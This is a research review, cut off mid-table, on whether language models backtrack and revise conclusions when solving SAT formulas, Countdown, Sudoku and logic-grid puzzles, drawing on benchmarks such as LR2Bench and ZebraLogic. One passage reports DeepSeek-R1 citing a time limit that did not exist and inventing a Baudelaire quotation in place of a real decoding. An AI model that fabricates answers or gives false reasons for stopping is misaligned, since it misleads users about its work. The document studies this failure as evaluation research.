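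The four conventional models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3) did well on the easy formulas at either end, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region. DeepSeek-R1, the one reasoning model in the main comparison, also did worse on hard formulas, but it still scored higher on them than the others did on easy ones. The conventional models did better when more of the possible assignments were solutions, as they would if they were partly guessing, while R1's accuracy stayed about the same.

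Hazra and colleagues compared the models' traces with known search algorithms. GPT-4o assigned values greedily and didn't backtrack. R1 guessed values, worked out their consequences, and returned to an earlier guess when it met a conflict, sometimes skipping over guesses that hadn't contributed to the conflict.

In one of its failures, R1 was given a 10-variable formula that had a solution. It set variable 6 to true, deduced that variable 3 was therefore true, and later reached a conflict. It correctly traced the conflict to variable 6 and changed that variable to false, but it kept variable 3 as true even though that deduction depended on the old value. It then used variable 3 to deduce that variable 2 was false, soon met another conflict, and abandoned the branch. It eventually concluded that the formula might be unsatisfiable, though it had left part of the search unexplored.

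R1 also overlooked clauses, in one case considering only 47 of 48. Its search was less organised on the menu puzzles than on the number lists, although the underlying problems were the same. These observations come from reading selected traces, so they show what R1 could do and how it could fail, but not how often.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking, because R1 could write up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning, while the conventional models were limited to 8,000 to 16,000 tokens for their whole output. R1 was trained from the base model DeepSeek V3, so the gap between those two shows that the additional training mattered, but not how much of the gain came from revising conclusions rather than working for longer.

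The low scores in the hard region are also difficult to interpret. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) compared two families of unsatisfiable formulas with nearly the same number of clauses per variable. A standard solver ran into up to 51 times as many conflicts on one family as on the other. If models struggled for the same reason as solvers, they should have done worse on the high-conflict family. Two of the three models did, by 20 and 17 percentage points, but the third did better on it by 32. Verma excluded a fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, because it usually gave no readable verdict. A drop in accuracy where solvers need the most search is therefore weak evidence that a model fails for lack of search.

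### One long search or many short attempts

A model can either correct its mistakes or solve the puzzle several times from the beginning and keep an answer that passes a check. Researchers have compared the two approaches on Countdown, a game in which the player combines a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once.

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used this game in an early attempt to teach backtracking. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, they wrote out a program's whole search as text, including the dead ends, and trained a small language model on the result. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example in the same format, with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. The search first tries 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 10 and 3. These make 13 or 7, so it goes back. It then tries 2 × 3 = 6, which with 5 makes 11 or 1, so it goes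 back and finds 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10.

According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the training set had 500,000 such searches, only 57% of which reached the target. Gandhi and colleagues report that their model was 25% more accurate than models trained only on the best path to each solution. After further training, their models solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems. These results showed that a language model could learn from examples containing mistakes, but not that backtracking was the best use of the extra computation.

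In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared backtracking within a single trace to making many independent attempts, at equal compute. They trained small models from scratch on Countdown with four numbers and on hard Sudoku puzzles with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. One kind of model learned from complete search traces and wrote one trace of up to 4,096 tokens. The other learned only from correct solutions and tried each puzzle many times, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right.

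They measured computation in arithmetic operations because one long trace requires more computation than several short ones with the same total length. The model uses all the earlier tokens in a trace to generate each new one, and the computation for this step grows with the square of the trace's length. It is about eight times as much for one trace of 4,096 tokens as for eight traces of 512.

On Countdown, independent attempts solved more puzzles than backtracking at every budget, though backtracking did better on Sudoku. One of two reasons Qin and colleagues identified for the Countdown result was that the backtracking model copied the search traces it was trained on, including their inefficiencies. The program that generated those traces solved only 57% of the puzzles, and enlarging the model from 3 million to 144 million parameters did not improve its results. The model trained on solutions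 did improve with size, and usually found an answer within ten attempts.

The traces were also too detailed. A new model trained on traces that left out one intermediate step solved 124 of 200 test puzzles at the largest budget, compared with 102 for the original model. This was roughly level with the result from independent attempts.

The researchers attribute the difference between the games to search depth. Countdown with four numbers takes three operations, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 cells to fill. To test this, they deepened Countdown by joining two problems, so that the player had to reach one target before starting on the next. The advantage of independent attempts shrank and sometimes reversed. They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in about ten more cells, which narrowed the advantage of backtracking for the 38-million-parameter models, but the result for the 17-million-parameter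 models was unclear.

Being able to revise earlier choices probably matters more when a problem requires more of them. If each choice is right with probability 0.9, an attempt with three choices succeeds 73% of the time, and a few attempts will almost certainly include a correct one. With 55 choices, an attempt succeeds 0.3% of the time, and a solver would need over 300 attempts on average. A model that can go back can keep the choices it got right instead of starting over.

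The researchers then trained the Countdown models further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. The backtracking model now solved nearly 70% of puzzles, well above the 57% solved by the program it had learned from, and its search no longer closely followed that program's. The other model became much better at its first attempt, solving just over 40% of puzzles, but its attempts became so similar that making more of them helped little. Tests of a model trained only to imitate a search may therefore underestimate what backtracking can do.

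The comparison favours independent attempts in one respect: it assumes that something outside the model can recognise a correct answer, and it ignores the computation this takes. A short program can do this for Countdown and Sudoku. When the researchers instead took the most common answer, Countdown accuracy was about the same as with a single attempt, although voting is less suitable for Countdown because the game often has several correct solutions. Independent attempts still rely on a consistency check, but it happens once, after the reasoning is finished.

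### Restarting after a conflict

The Sudoku network of Davis and colleagues falls between these two approaches. It checks for conflicts as it goes but starts again whenever it finds one. At each step it removes digits that it classifies as impossible. If the grid is neither finished nor in conflict, it picks an open cell at random and fills in the digit it scores highest. It works on 64 copies of the puzzle in parallel and resets any copy that reaches a conflict to the original puzzle.

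The researchers compared this with returning to an earlier guess. They also tested whether it helped to stop the network from choosing the same digit again at that guess. The table gives the share of puzzles solved and, in brackets, the average number of network calls per solved puzzle.

| Where the search resumes | Digit still allowed | Digit excluded |
|---|---|---|
| The original puzzle | 99.9% (3.9) | does not apply |
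| Just before the latest guess | 79.5% (36.9) | 99.0% (7.3) |
| Usually one or two guesses back | 98.3% (9.0) | 99.9% (3.9) |
| Before a random earlier guess | 99.8% (4.0) | 99.9% (3.1) |

The best backtracking method solved only as many puzzles as restarting, though it used slightly fewer calls. On a version of the network with half as much training, returning to a random earlier guess gained 0.2 percentage points but gave ten wrong answers, compared with five for restarting.

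Returning to the latest guess without excluding the digit was by far the worst method. The network's only input is the restored grid, which doesn't record earlier attempts, so if it picks the same cell again, it will usually choose the same digit and reach the same conflict. The mistake may also have come before the latest guess, in which case the restored grid already has no solution. Unless the network detects this, it will keep guessing, reaching a conflict and returning to the same grid.

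Excluding the digit fixes much of this, because each failure leaves fewer options. Ordinary depth-first backtracking also excludes digits that fail. Once a cell has no digits left, the copy restarts from the original puzzle, which removes every wrong guess and wrong deduction without having to find the cause of the conflict.

This network can also restart with little computation because it can redo its early deductions in a few calls, whereas a language model would have to write them all out again.

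## Scores on whole puzzles

Marking a final answer is much easier than labelling a reasoning trace, so most puzzle tests for language models score only the answer. LR2Bench, which Chen and colleagues released in February 2025, is the test aimed most directly at revision. They chose constraint satisfaction problems because these have no set path to the solution, and they assume that solving them takes revision. The scores don't show whether that assumption is true. They are also out of date by now, but they show how a model can get much of a puzzle right and still fail to solve it.

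### The puzzles in LR2Bench

The benchmark has 850 puzzles of six kinds. Chen and colleagues classify each kind by whether its constraints involve general knowledge, logic or positions in a grid.

| Kind | Puzzles | Sizes | Source | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossword | 150 | 50 each of 5×5, 10×10 and 15×15 | Los Angeles Times and Vulture | knowledge, position |
| Acrostic | 100 | 50 easy, 50 hard | Printable Puzzles | knowledge, position |
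| Logic puzzle | 200 | 50 each with 4, 5, 6 and 7 categories | Printable Puzzles | logic |
| Cryptogram | 100 | 50 easy, 50 hard | Printable Puzzles | knowledge |
| Sudoku | 200 | 50 easy and 50 hard, in both 4×4 and 9×9 | 1sudoku | logic, position |
| Drop quote | 100 | 50 easy, 50 hard | easy ones compiled by the researchers, hard ones from Printable Puzzles | knowledge, position |

In an acrostic, the answers to clues supply numbered letters that spell a hidden quotation. A cryptogram is a quotation in which each letter stands for a different one. A drop quote lists the letters that belong in each column of a grid, and the solver works out which row each letter goes in. The logic puzzles have four items in every category, so the number of possible grids rises from 13,824 with four categories to about 191 million with seven.

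More than half of the puzzles depend on knowing words, facts or typical phrases. A model can fail a crossword because it doesn't know an answer, however carefully it checks its work. The logic puzzles and Sudokus are therefore better tests of reasoning than the other four kinds.

The models worked in text, without code or a solver. Each prompt explained the rules, gave two worked examples and offered some advice. The Sudoku prompt included a note that models might need to backtrack if a trial number led to a contradiction. The logic puzzle prompt included an instruction to "apply each clue one by one", and all the prompts called for a response without "redundant and repeating content". Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether models reflect spontaneously, but the Sudoku advice encouraged backtracking. The logic puzzle advice may have discouraged rechecking, since a model that went through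 the clues once and then answered was partly following its instructions.

### Four ways to score an answer

Every puzzle has several parts, such as the words of a crossword or the cells of a Sudoku. Suppose there are N parts, with correct answers g₁ to g_N, and the model answers p₁ to p_N. Chen and colleagues define four metrics for each puzzle:

- Completion ratio = (number of parts where pᵢ is not blank) / N
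- Subtask accuracy = (number of parts where pᵢ = gᵢ) / N
- Exact match = 1 if subtask accuracy is 1, and 0 otherwise
- 50% partial match = 1 if subtask accuracy is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise

The puzzle about Eva, Finn and Gita has six parts: a day and an instrument for each person. In the solution, Finn plays the cello on Monday, Gita the flute on Tuesday and Eva the drums on Wednesday. Suppose a model answers that Gita plays the flute on Tuesday, Eva plays the drums on Monday and Finn plays the cello, but gives no day for Finn. It has filled in five parts, so its completion ratio is 5/6, or 83%. Four of those are right, so its subtask accuracy is 4/6, or 67%. It scores 0 on exact match and 1 on partial match.

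The researchers average each metric within each of the six kinds of puzzle, then weight the kinds equally in the overall score, so 100 acrostics count as much as 200 Sudokus.

The published completion ratios don't quite fit the formula. For every group of 50 puzzles, the ratio is a multiple of 2%, as it would be if each puzzle counted as either answered or unanswered. The ratios are best read as the share of puzzles for which the model gave any answer.

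### Results from early 2025

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models, five of them reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest average exact match (the percentage of puzzles solved completely) at 23.6%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 20.0%. The best conventional model, GPT-4o, scored only 3.2%, but it got 43.7% of the parts right, compared with 58.7% for o1-preview. The table gives the exact match for each of these models.

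| Kind | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossword | 24.7 | 16.7 | 1.3 |
| Acrostic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logic puzzle | 41.0 | 42.5 | 3.5 |
| Cryptogram | 13.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Sudoku | 50.0 | 50.0 | 14.5 |
| Drop quote | 13.0 | 7.0 | 0 |

The gap between reasoning models and conventional ones was widest on logic puzzles and Sudoku. It also appeared between two models of the same size from the Qwen team. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, solved 19.5% of the logic puzzles and 31.5% of the Sudokus, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved none of the logic puzzles and 3.5% of the Sudokus. As in the comparison by Hazra and colleagues, the reasoning models also generated many more tokens. o1-preview averaged about 11,400 per puzzle, compared with about 1,500 for GPT-4o.

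Sudoku scores varied sharply with grid size, which the averages don't show. Both o1-preview and R1 solved all 100 of the 4×4 puzzles, while GPT-4o solved 29. No model solved any of the 100 puzzles at 9×9, so the whole gap in Sudoku scores comes from the 4×4 grids. On the 9×9 grids, GPT-4o got more cells right than o1-preview, partly because o1-preview left 17 of the puzzles unanswered.

The model o1-preview solved 92% of logic puzzles with four categories, 48% with five, 14% with six and 10% with seven. GPT-4o solved 14% of the four-category puzzles and none of the larger ones. R1 did better with seven categories (28%) than with six (16%), so size is only a rough guide to difficulty.

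None of the 16 models solved an acrostic, although o1-preview got about two thirds of the parts right. An easy acrostic has about 110 letters and a hard one about 214. If a model got each letter right independently with probability 0.99, it would complete only 33% of the easy acrostics and 12% of the hard ones. It is therefore hard to tell from a score of zero why the models failed.

### Many correct parts, few correct puzzles

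Chen and colleagues attribute the gap between subtask accuracy and exact match on word puzzles to models not checking their answers against each other. A crossword clue may have several plausible answers, and the letters shared with crossing words show which one is right. A model that answers each clue separately will get many words right but complete few grids.

But errors also add up when a puzzle has many parts, as they do in single-pass deduction. GPT-4o filled in 55% of the blanks correctly on the smallest logic puzzles, which have 12 blanks each. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved fewer than one puzzle in a thousand. It solved 14%, presumably because some puzzles were easier than others and its errors came in clusters. A large gap between accuracy on blanks and accuracy on whole puzzles is therefore to be expected, whether or not a model cross-checks its answers.

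The small crosswords allow a better test, because the prompt asks for the across words and the down words separately. The 5×5 crosswords printed in the paper have five of each. To solve one, a model that ignores the crossings has to get all ten words right, while a model whose words always agree where they cross needs only the five across words, which determine the down words. The table compares the two predictions with the results, assuming that errors are otherwise independent.

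| Model | Words right | Predicted share solved, crossings ignored | Predicted share solved, crossings agree | Actual share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 4% | 21% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.2% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| o1-preview | 95.1% | 61% | 78% | 74% |

These predictions are rough, because there are only 50 puzzles of this size and some are bound to be harder than others. Still, the results suggest that GPT-4o ignored the crossings and that the two reasoning models used them. This supports Chen and colleagues' explanation, at least for crosswords, but it isn't evidence of revision. A solver that fills in the crossing letters before choosing the next word will also produce a consistent grid, and it may never have to remove a word.

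The easy 4×4 Sudokus show a similar difference between models with almost the same subtask accuracy. GPT-4o got 68% of the parts right and solved 13 of the 50 puzzles, while QwQ-32B-Preview got 64% right and solved 30. QwQ gave an answer to only 33 puzzles, so nearly all the grids it finished were correct. GPT-4o answered all 50 but usually made at least one error. The scores can't distinguish a model that keeps working until its grid is consistent from one that makes few errors in the first place but sometimes runs out of space, because either would produce QwQ's pattern.

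### How the models failed

Chen and colleagues also read some of the responses and describe three ways models failed: not checking conclusions against all the clues, getting stuck on a contradiction, and giving up. They count how often models gave up, but give only examples of the other two failures.

Their example of missing checks is GPT-4o's answer to a logic puzzle with nine clues about four commuters, each with an anniversary, a vehicle and a famous cousin. GPT-4o correctly concludes that Malia is Liam Neeson's cousin and rides the mountain bike. It then writes that Bradley "could be" the skateboard rider and Asher "could be" Tom Cruise's cousin, and puts both in its answer as if it had established them. The answer breaks two clues. It gives the rider of the 10-speed bike an anniversary on March 6, although clue 7 allows only January 28 or November 23. It also puts the anniversary of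 Robert Duvall's cousin before the segway rider's, although clue 3 requires the opposite.

GPT-4o filled seven of the 12 blanks correctly, so this answer counts as a partial match. Checking it against the clues would have exposed both errors, but the model had also stopped deducing too early. Clues 4, 6, 7 and 8 imply that Morgan Freeman's cousin rides the skateboard, and the rest can then be solved without guessing. The wrong entries were untested possibilities rather than the results of a false deduction.

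The example of a model stuck on a contradiction does contain a false deduction. Llama-3.1-70B had to match four runners with finishing times, breads and fruits. It ruled out every finishing time for Cassidy, a clear contradiction, and then kept repeating the sentences that ruled them out instead of rechecking two earlier mistakes. It had concluded that Grace bought the matzo, although clue 1 and Savannah's finishing time together show that Savannah did. It had also rejected Cassidy's correct time, 3 minutes 8 seconds, without a valid reason.

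QwQ-32B-Preview got stuck in a different way, on what appears to be the commuter puzzle. It treated as settled that the November 23 anniversary belonged to Malia or Kayla, when it belongs to Asher. It then tried March 6 and November 2 as Bradley's anniversary and rejected both, although November 2 is correct. It then gave its "best possible answer". Chen and colleagues print only parts of the trace, so it isn't certain that the false deduction caused both rejections. But the trace fits the danger described earlier, that a false deduction leads a model to reject correct guesses.

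Chen and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on how common such loops are. They measured how often responses repeated the same sequences of ten words or word pieces, leaving out Sudoku because working cell by cell is naturally repetitive. Models with more repetitive responses completed fewer puzzles. The researchers say the repetition mainly occurs when models meet contradictions, but they don't report how many repetitive responses contained one. QwQ repeated itself relatively little but still left many puzzles unfinished, because it kept trying possibilities without reaching a conclusion.

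Fifty cryptogram responses from each of two models were read to count how often the models gave up. R1 settled for its most likely answer in 39 of its 50 responses, citing limited time, although the prompt set no time limit. QwQ gave up with only a partial answer in 26 and reached its 32,000-token limit in another 15.

In one example, R1 tried to decode a quotation from Charles Baudelaire whose first word had two letters. After a long attempt, it answered "The beautiful is the shadow of the true", which can't be the solution because its first word has three letters. R1 made up a plausible Baudelaire line instead of decoding the text. Its completion ratio on cryptograms was 100%, so a model can give up without lowering that metric. The count also covers only one kind of puzzle, and even o1-preview solved only 13% of those.

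### Logic grid puzzles after LR2Bench

LR2Bench is little help in judging newer models because, in September 2025, Chen and colleagues' public leaderboard still listed only the 16 models from the paper, with a top score of 23.6%. On other benchmarks with more recent results, models have largely solved logic grid puzzles with up to six people and six categories, and some can solve most of a set of hand-made Sudokus. But in early 2026, the best models still failed on most of the less familiar grid puzzles in one large test. More capable models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what the best models can do now. There are no comparable recent scores for LR2Bench's acrostics, cryptograms and drop quotes.

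The main benchmark for logic grid puzzles is ZebraLogic, which Lin and co-authors introduced in 2025. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of 1,000 puzzles, ranging from two entities with two properties each to six entities with six properties each. A puzzle with N entities and M properties has (N!)^M possible ways to fill in the grid, or about 10^17 for the largest puzzles. That is far more than for any logic puzzle in LR2Bench.

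*Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Meituan, gives ZebraLogic scores for seven reasoning models, all above 90%. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking scored highest, at 97.5%. The report lists ZebraLogic under general reasoning, separately from its tests of tool use, so the models presumably did not use tools. In February 2026, Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, listed a score of 98.8% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, but this is weaker evidence than a score reported by the people who ran the test.

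A model no longer needs a long reasoning trace to score well on logic grid puzzles. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives Meituan's chat model a score of 89.3% on ZebraLogic, in a comparison that ran other models with their long reasoning switched off. In early 2025, GPT-4o solved 3.5% of the logic puzzles in LR2Bench. The two sets of puzzles differ, however, and ZebraLogic includes many very small ones.

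Skaisgiris and colleagues used a conventional solver for the search. A language model translates each clue into a tool call, and the solver looks for grids that satisfy all the translated clues. If it finds none, it reports that the translation is too strict, and if it finds several, it reports that the translation is too loose. The model then revises its translation and tries again. Devstral Small 2, a model with 24 billion parameters, solved 97.9% of ZebraLogic this way. Skaisgiris and colleagues call this a new record because o3-mini still led the official leaderboard in June 2026 with 91.7%, but Qwen3 had already reached 97.5% in 2025.

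The feedback made no difference to Devstral's score, because its first translations were already good enough, but it raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 69.4% to 84.7%. This is a limited form of revision, because the solver detects the conflict and does all the deduction, and the model only has to find the clue it misread.

The researchers also made 400 larger puzzles, called ZebraExtreme, with seven or eight entities and up to ten properties. With the solver and its feedback, gpt-oss-20b solved 84.75% of them. No model tested without a solver solved more than 1.25%. Those models had 30 billion parameters or fewer and could write at most about 30,000 tokens, so the result doesn't show how the strongest models would do.

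Scores on such tests depend heavily on the token limit. Without a solver, the thinking version of Qwen3-30B solved 35.5% of ZebraLogic puzzles under a 4,096-token limit, about half as many as the version without long reasoning. Truncation seems a more likely cause than the one Skaisgiris and colleagues suggest, which is that extended reasoning may confuse the model. With the solver but no feedback, the thinking version solved 30.2% of ZebraLogic puzzles and 54.5% of the much larger ZebraExtreme puzzles, where the token limit was more than seven times as high.

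As more models get near-perfect scores on older tests, those tests also stop distinguishing between them. *HyperLogic* (2026) reports that three leading models differed by at most three percentage points on five of seven existing reasoning benchmarks. On its own harder set of Chinese logic problems, seven models scored from 44.6% to 77.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 74.2%.

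### Sudoku and its variants

Success on logic grids doesn't carry over reliably to Sudoku. Sakana AI (2025) released Sudoku-Bench in March 2025 with both traditional puzzles and modern variants that add extra rules. In one variant, the digits along a drawn line must alternate between odd and even. The set includes 100 puzzles made by hand at Nikoli, the Japanese publisher that gave Sudoku its name. Sakana AI chose handmade puzzles because they usually contain an idea that lets a person solve them without trying many numbers.

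Sakana AI describes a failure much like those in LR2Bench. Models place digits in steps that each look consistent, then reach a contradiction late in the puzzle. They either submit an almost complete grid or declare the puzzle unsolvable. Sakana AI doesn't say how often this happened. Seely (2025) reported in May that leading models solved fewer than 15% of the puzzles in Sakana AI's benchmark without help.

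Four months later, the LongCat-Flash-Thinking report gave much higher scores for some models, but only on the 100 Nikoli puzzles. The table shows these alongside the same models' ZebraLogic scores.

| Model | ZebraLogic (%) | Nikoli Sudokus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 97.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking | 96.1 | 1 |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | 95.5 | 56 |
| o3 | 94.3 | 70 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 92.7 | 63 |
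| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 90.9 | 1 |

All seven models score similarly on ZebraLogic's logic grids, but on Sudoku three solve more than half the puzzles and the other four solve almost none. The model with the best ZebraLogic score solved two Sudokus. ZebraLogic doesn't measure whatever separates the two groups, which could be persistence in a long search, accuracy in reading positions from text, or training on similar puzzles. The cause can't be determined from the scores alone.

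Results on other Sudoku sets are lower. In March 2026, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the top score, 25.7%, on the 9×9 puzzles of "SudokuBench", which is probably the same benchmark. If so, the figure would include the variants with extra rules, which would help explain why it is so far below 63%. Scores depend heavily on the set of puzzles, so no single score shows how well models solve Sudoku.

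### Pencil puzzles with and without a checker

Sudoku is one of 20 kinds of puzzle in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026). Others include Slitherlink, which involves drawing a single loop along the edges of cells, and Nurikabe, which involves shading cells to leave islands of given sizes. Waugh selected 15 puzzles of each kind from a database of more than 62,000 and used a solver to confirm that each has exactly one solution. People share these puzzles online but seldom post the solutions, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

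Waugh tested 51 models in two ways. In the direct mode, a model had to give its complete solution in a single response, without tools. In the agentic mode, it could make moves one at a time, run a program that checks the board, and reset the puzzle. The checker reports which rule is broken and where, such as two shaded cells that touch. It doesn't suggest moves or search for a solution.

In the direct mode, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking solved the most puzzles, 27.3% of the 300, followed by GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting with 27.0%. GPT-5.2's score is probably too low, because a server time limit apparently caused 35% of its requests to fail before it returned an answer. It solved about 41% of the puzzles it answered, though the failed requests may well have been for harder puzzles.

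GPT-5.2 reached 56.0% in the agentic mode, the highest score in the study. On the puzzles it attempted in both modes, access to the checker raised its score from 20.2% to 56.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking gained much less, rising from 28.6% to 33.3%. Without extended thinking, it solved none of 30 puzzles directly and nine with the checker.

The checker handles the first step in revision, detecting the conflict, and leaves the rest to the model. The size of GPT-5.2's gain therefore suggests that failing to notice conflicts was a large part of its difficulty. But the agentic mode also let the model work through many turns, with a median of 29 and a maximum of 1,221 across all the models, and start again at any point. Waugh doesn't test extra turns without the checker, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the checker and how much from the extra turns.

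Difficulty varied greatly between kinds of puzzle. GPT-5.2 solved every example of Norinori, where the solver shades pairs of neighbouring cells, but the best score on Heyawake, another shading puzzle, was 6.7%. The best score on Sudoku was 33.3%. These figures come from a single run on at most 15 puzzles of each kind, so one more solved puzzle would raise a score by about seven percentage points or more. Models solved at least one puzzle of each of the 20 kinds, but 49% of the puzzles were not solved by any model in either mode.

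*LongCoT* (2026) tests whether models can keep a very long chain of reasoning correct. It has 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic, each of which takes tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens to solve. Leading models can manage each step on its own, so a wrong answer should reflect the length of the chain and how the steps depend on each other. When the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%. The abstract doesn't say whether the models could use tools. Its scores also combine all five subjects, so they don't show how models did on the logic problems.

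## Whether a hard puzzle tests revision

Chen and colleagues assume that solving the puzzles in LR2Bench takes revision, and they read the near-zero scores of conventional models as a sign of how essential revision is. The argument is that a model can't backtrack if it fails a puzzle that requires backtracking. This holds only if the puzzle forces any solver to backtrack, the model finds it hard because of the search, and nothing else caused the failure, such as a token limit or a puzzle with no solution. Published tests have fallen short on each of these points.

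### Puzzles that need no guess

The four-by-four Sudoku with which Chen and colleagues illustrate reflection doesn't require any. In this table, 0 marks an empty cell.

| Row | Puzzle | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 3 0 1 | 4 3 2 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 4 0 | 2 1 4 3 |
| 3 | 0 2 0 0 | 1 2 3 4 |
| 4 | 3 0 1 0 | 3 4 1 2 |

Because the third column already has a 4, the top row's third cell is 2 and its first is 4. The top right box now has 2, 1 and 4, so row 2 ends in 3. Row 2 still needs a 1 and a 2, and the second column already has a 2, so the row begins 2, 1. The first column then lacks only a 1, the second only a 4 and the third only a 3. That leaves a 4 for row 3 and a 2 for row 4.

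The ten empty cells can be filled one after another, with only one possible digit at each step. The model in the example, QwQ-32B-Preview, tried a 2 in the top left corner only because it had missed the first of these deductions. The backtracking that followed corrected this oversight and wasn't needed to solve the puzzle.

Many full-sized Sudokus are like this too. *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles* (Pelánek, 2014) describes two basic techniques. A naked single is a cell with only one possible digit, and a hidden single is a digit with only one possible cell in some row, column or box. Most published puzzles rated easy or mild need only these two. Harder ones can often be solved with more advanced rules. In *Nonrepetitive Paths and Cycles in Graphs with Application to Sudoku*, a larger set of rules solved all but 4.4% of 33,302 randomly generated puzzles without backtracking. The 4.4%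 figure may be low for Sudoku in general, because the program that generated the puzzles built each one from a starting grid that its simplest rules could solve.

LR2Bench's 50 easy nine-by-nine Sudokus therefore probably need few guesses, if any. The same may be true of its four-by-four grids, which account for the whole gap in Sudoku scores between GPT-4o and the reasoning models. The commuter logic puzzle that GPT-4o failed can also be solved without guessing.

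A puzzle of this kind can still lead a model to revise, because the model may make a false deduction and have to withdraw it. But how much it revises then depends on how many mistakes it makes. A model that deduces accurately gets full marks without revising anything, and a low score could mean that a model makes many errors, doesn't repair them, or both.

### Counting forced guesses

A benchmark designer who knows the solution to a puzzle can work out how many guesses it forces:

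1. Fix a set of deduction rules.
2. Apply them until nothing more follows. If the grid is full, the puzzle forces no guess.
3. Otherwise, fill in one open cell with its correct digit and apply the rules again. Do this for each open cell in turn.
4. If no single cell is enough to complete the grid, try pairs of cells, then sets of three, and so on. The smallest number that works is the number of forced guesses.

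Watanabe (2013), in *Difficult Sudoku Puzzles Created by Replica Exchange Monte Carlo Method*, defines a puzzle's depth as the fewest guesses needed to solve it when the only other step allowed is filling a cell that has one possible digit left. A puzzle from 2012 that Watanabe took to be the world's hardest had a depth of 8. Watanabe then searched by computer for harder puzzles and found one with a depth of 10. In a note added to the paper, Watanabe concedes that people can easily solve this puzzle by hand and that the definition of difficulty was inappropriate.

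The count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the solver's rules. In the four-variable problem from the first section, a solver that checks one variable at a time has to guess X, but one that considers Z and W together does not. A designer would need to choose rules that the tested models can apply reliably and publish them with the count.

A puzzle that forces the solver to guess doesn't necessarily force it to withdraw a guess, because the guess may be right. With two digits to choose from each time, a random guesser has a 1 in 256 chance of getting eight guesses in a row right. A deep puzzle therefore makes withdrawals very likely, but they are certain only if the solver must prove that its solution is the only one, since it then has to try the alternatives and reject them. Watanabe calls the number of guesses this takes the width, which averaged 2,257 for the 2012 puzzle.

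Even the width is only a count of guesses. A solver that deduces correctly never makes a false deduction, so no puzzle can force a solver to withdraw one.

With such counts, a designer could compare puzzles that differ in forced guesses but not in size. The material already exists for Sudoku. *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty* (Williams, 2026) uses 32,000 puzzles, 500 for each clue count from 17 to 80, and records how many cells remain empty after all naked and hidden singles are filled in. If, among puzzles with the same number of clues, a model's accuracy fell as more cells remained empty, the need to search would be a plausible reason. The average LR2Bench score can't show this, because it mixes puzzles that need guesses with ones that don't.

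### Difficulty for solvers and for people

Researchers often judge how hard a puzzle is by the effort a conventional solver spends on it, but that effort depends on the solver as well as the puzzle. Williams compares two 17-clue Sudokus that can be solved with naked and hidden singles alone. To prove that each solution was the only one, a general-purpose optimisation program needed no iterations of its main calculation for one puzzle and 16,367 for the other. When Williams switched off the program's preliminary simplification step, the figures became 16,681 and 26,353, so the apparently enormous difference in difficulty was largely due to that one setting.

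Solver effort is also a poor guide to how hard people find a puzzle. Pelánek compared several difficulty measures with human solving times on more than 1,700 Sudokus. Measures based on backtracking search predicted the times poorly, sometimes worse than counting the clues. A model of the logical steps people take did much better, with a correlation of 0.88. It was based on how complex each step was and how many different steps were available at a time.

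### Solver-hard formulas and language models

Verma tested whether the formulas that require the most search by a solver are also the ones that language models get wrong. The main comparison used Tseitin formulas, which describe a network of points joined by lines. Each line is a variable that counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. Each point has a rule for whether the sum of the lines meeting there must be odd or even.

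Adding the totals at all the points counts every line twice, once at each end, so the sum is always even. If an odd number of points must have odd totals, the sum would have to be odd, so the formula is UNSAT. For example, in a triangle with lines a, b and c, suppose a + b must be odd at one corner, while b + c and a + c must be even at the other two. The two even rules make all three variables equal, so a + b is even, which violates the rule at the first corner.

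This counting argument works on a network of any size, but standard SAT solvers don't use it. They combine clauses, so they have to work through the network piece by piece, and how long this takes depends on its shape. On a ladder, with two rails joined by rungs, a solver can start at one end and keep track of only the few lines that connect the finished part to the rest. In an expander, many lines lead out of every sizeable group of points, so there are no such narrow places. The shortest proofs that combine clauses grow exponentially with the size of the network for expanders, but far more slowly for ladders.

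Verma gave the expander and ladder formulas nearly the same number of clauses per variable, about 2.67 for the expanders. At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose had 51 times as many conflicts on expanders as on ladders. The expanders were also harder for five other solvers.

Three conventional models then classified each formula as SAT or UNSAT. Verma added random formulas with many clauses, which are UNSAT but easy for a solver, and satisfiable random formulas as a control. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on 60 formulas of each kind. The conflict counts are medians for Glucose on formulas with about 24 variables.

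| Formulas | Solver conflicts | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
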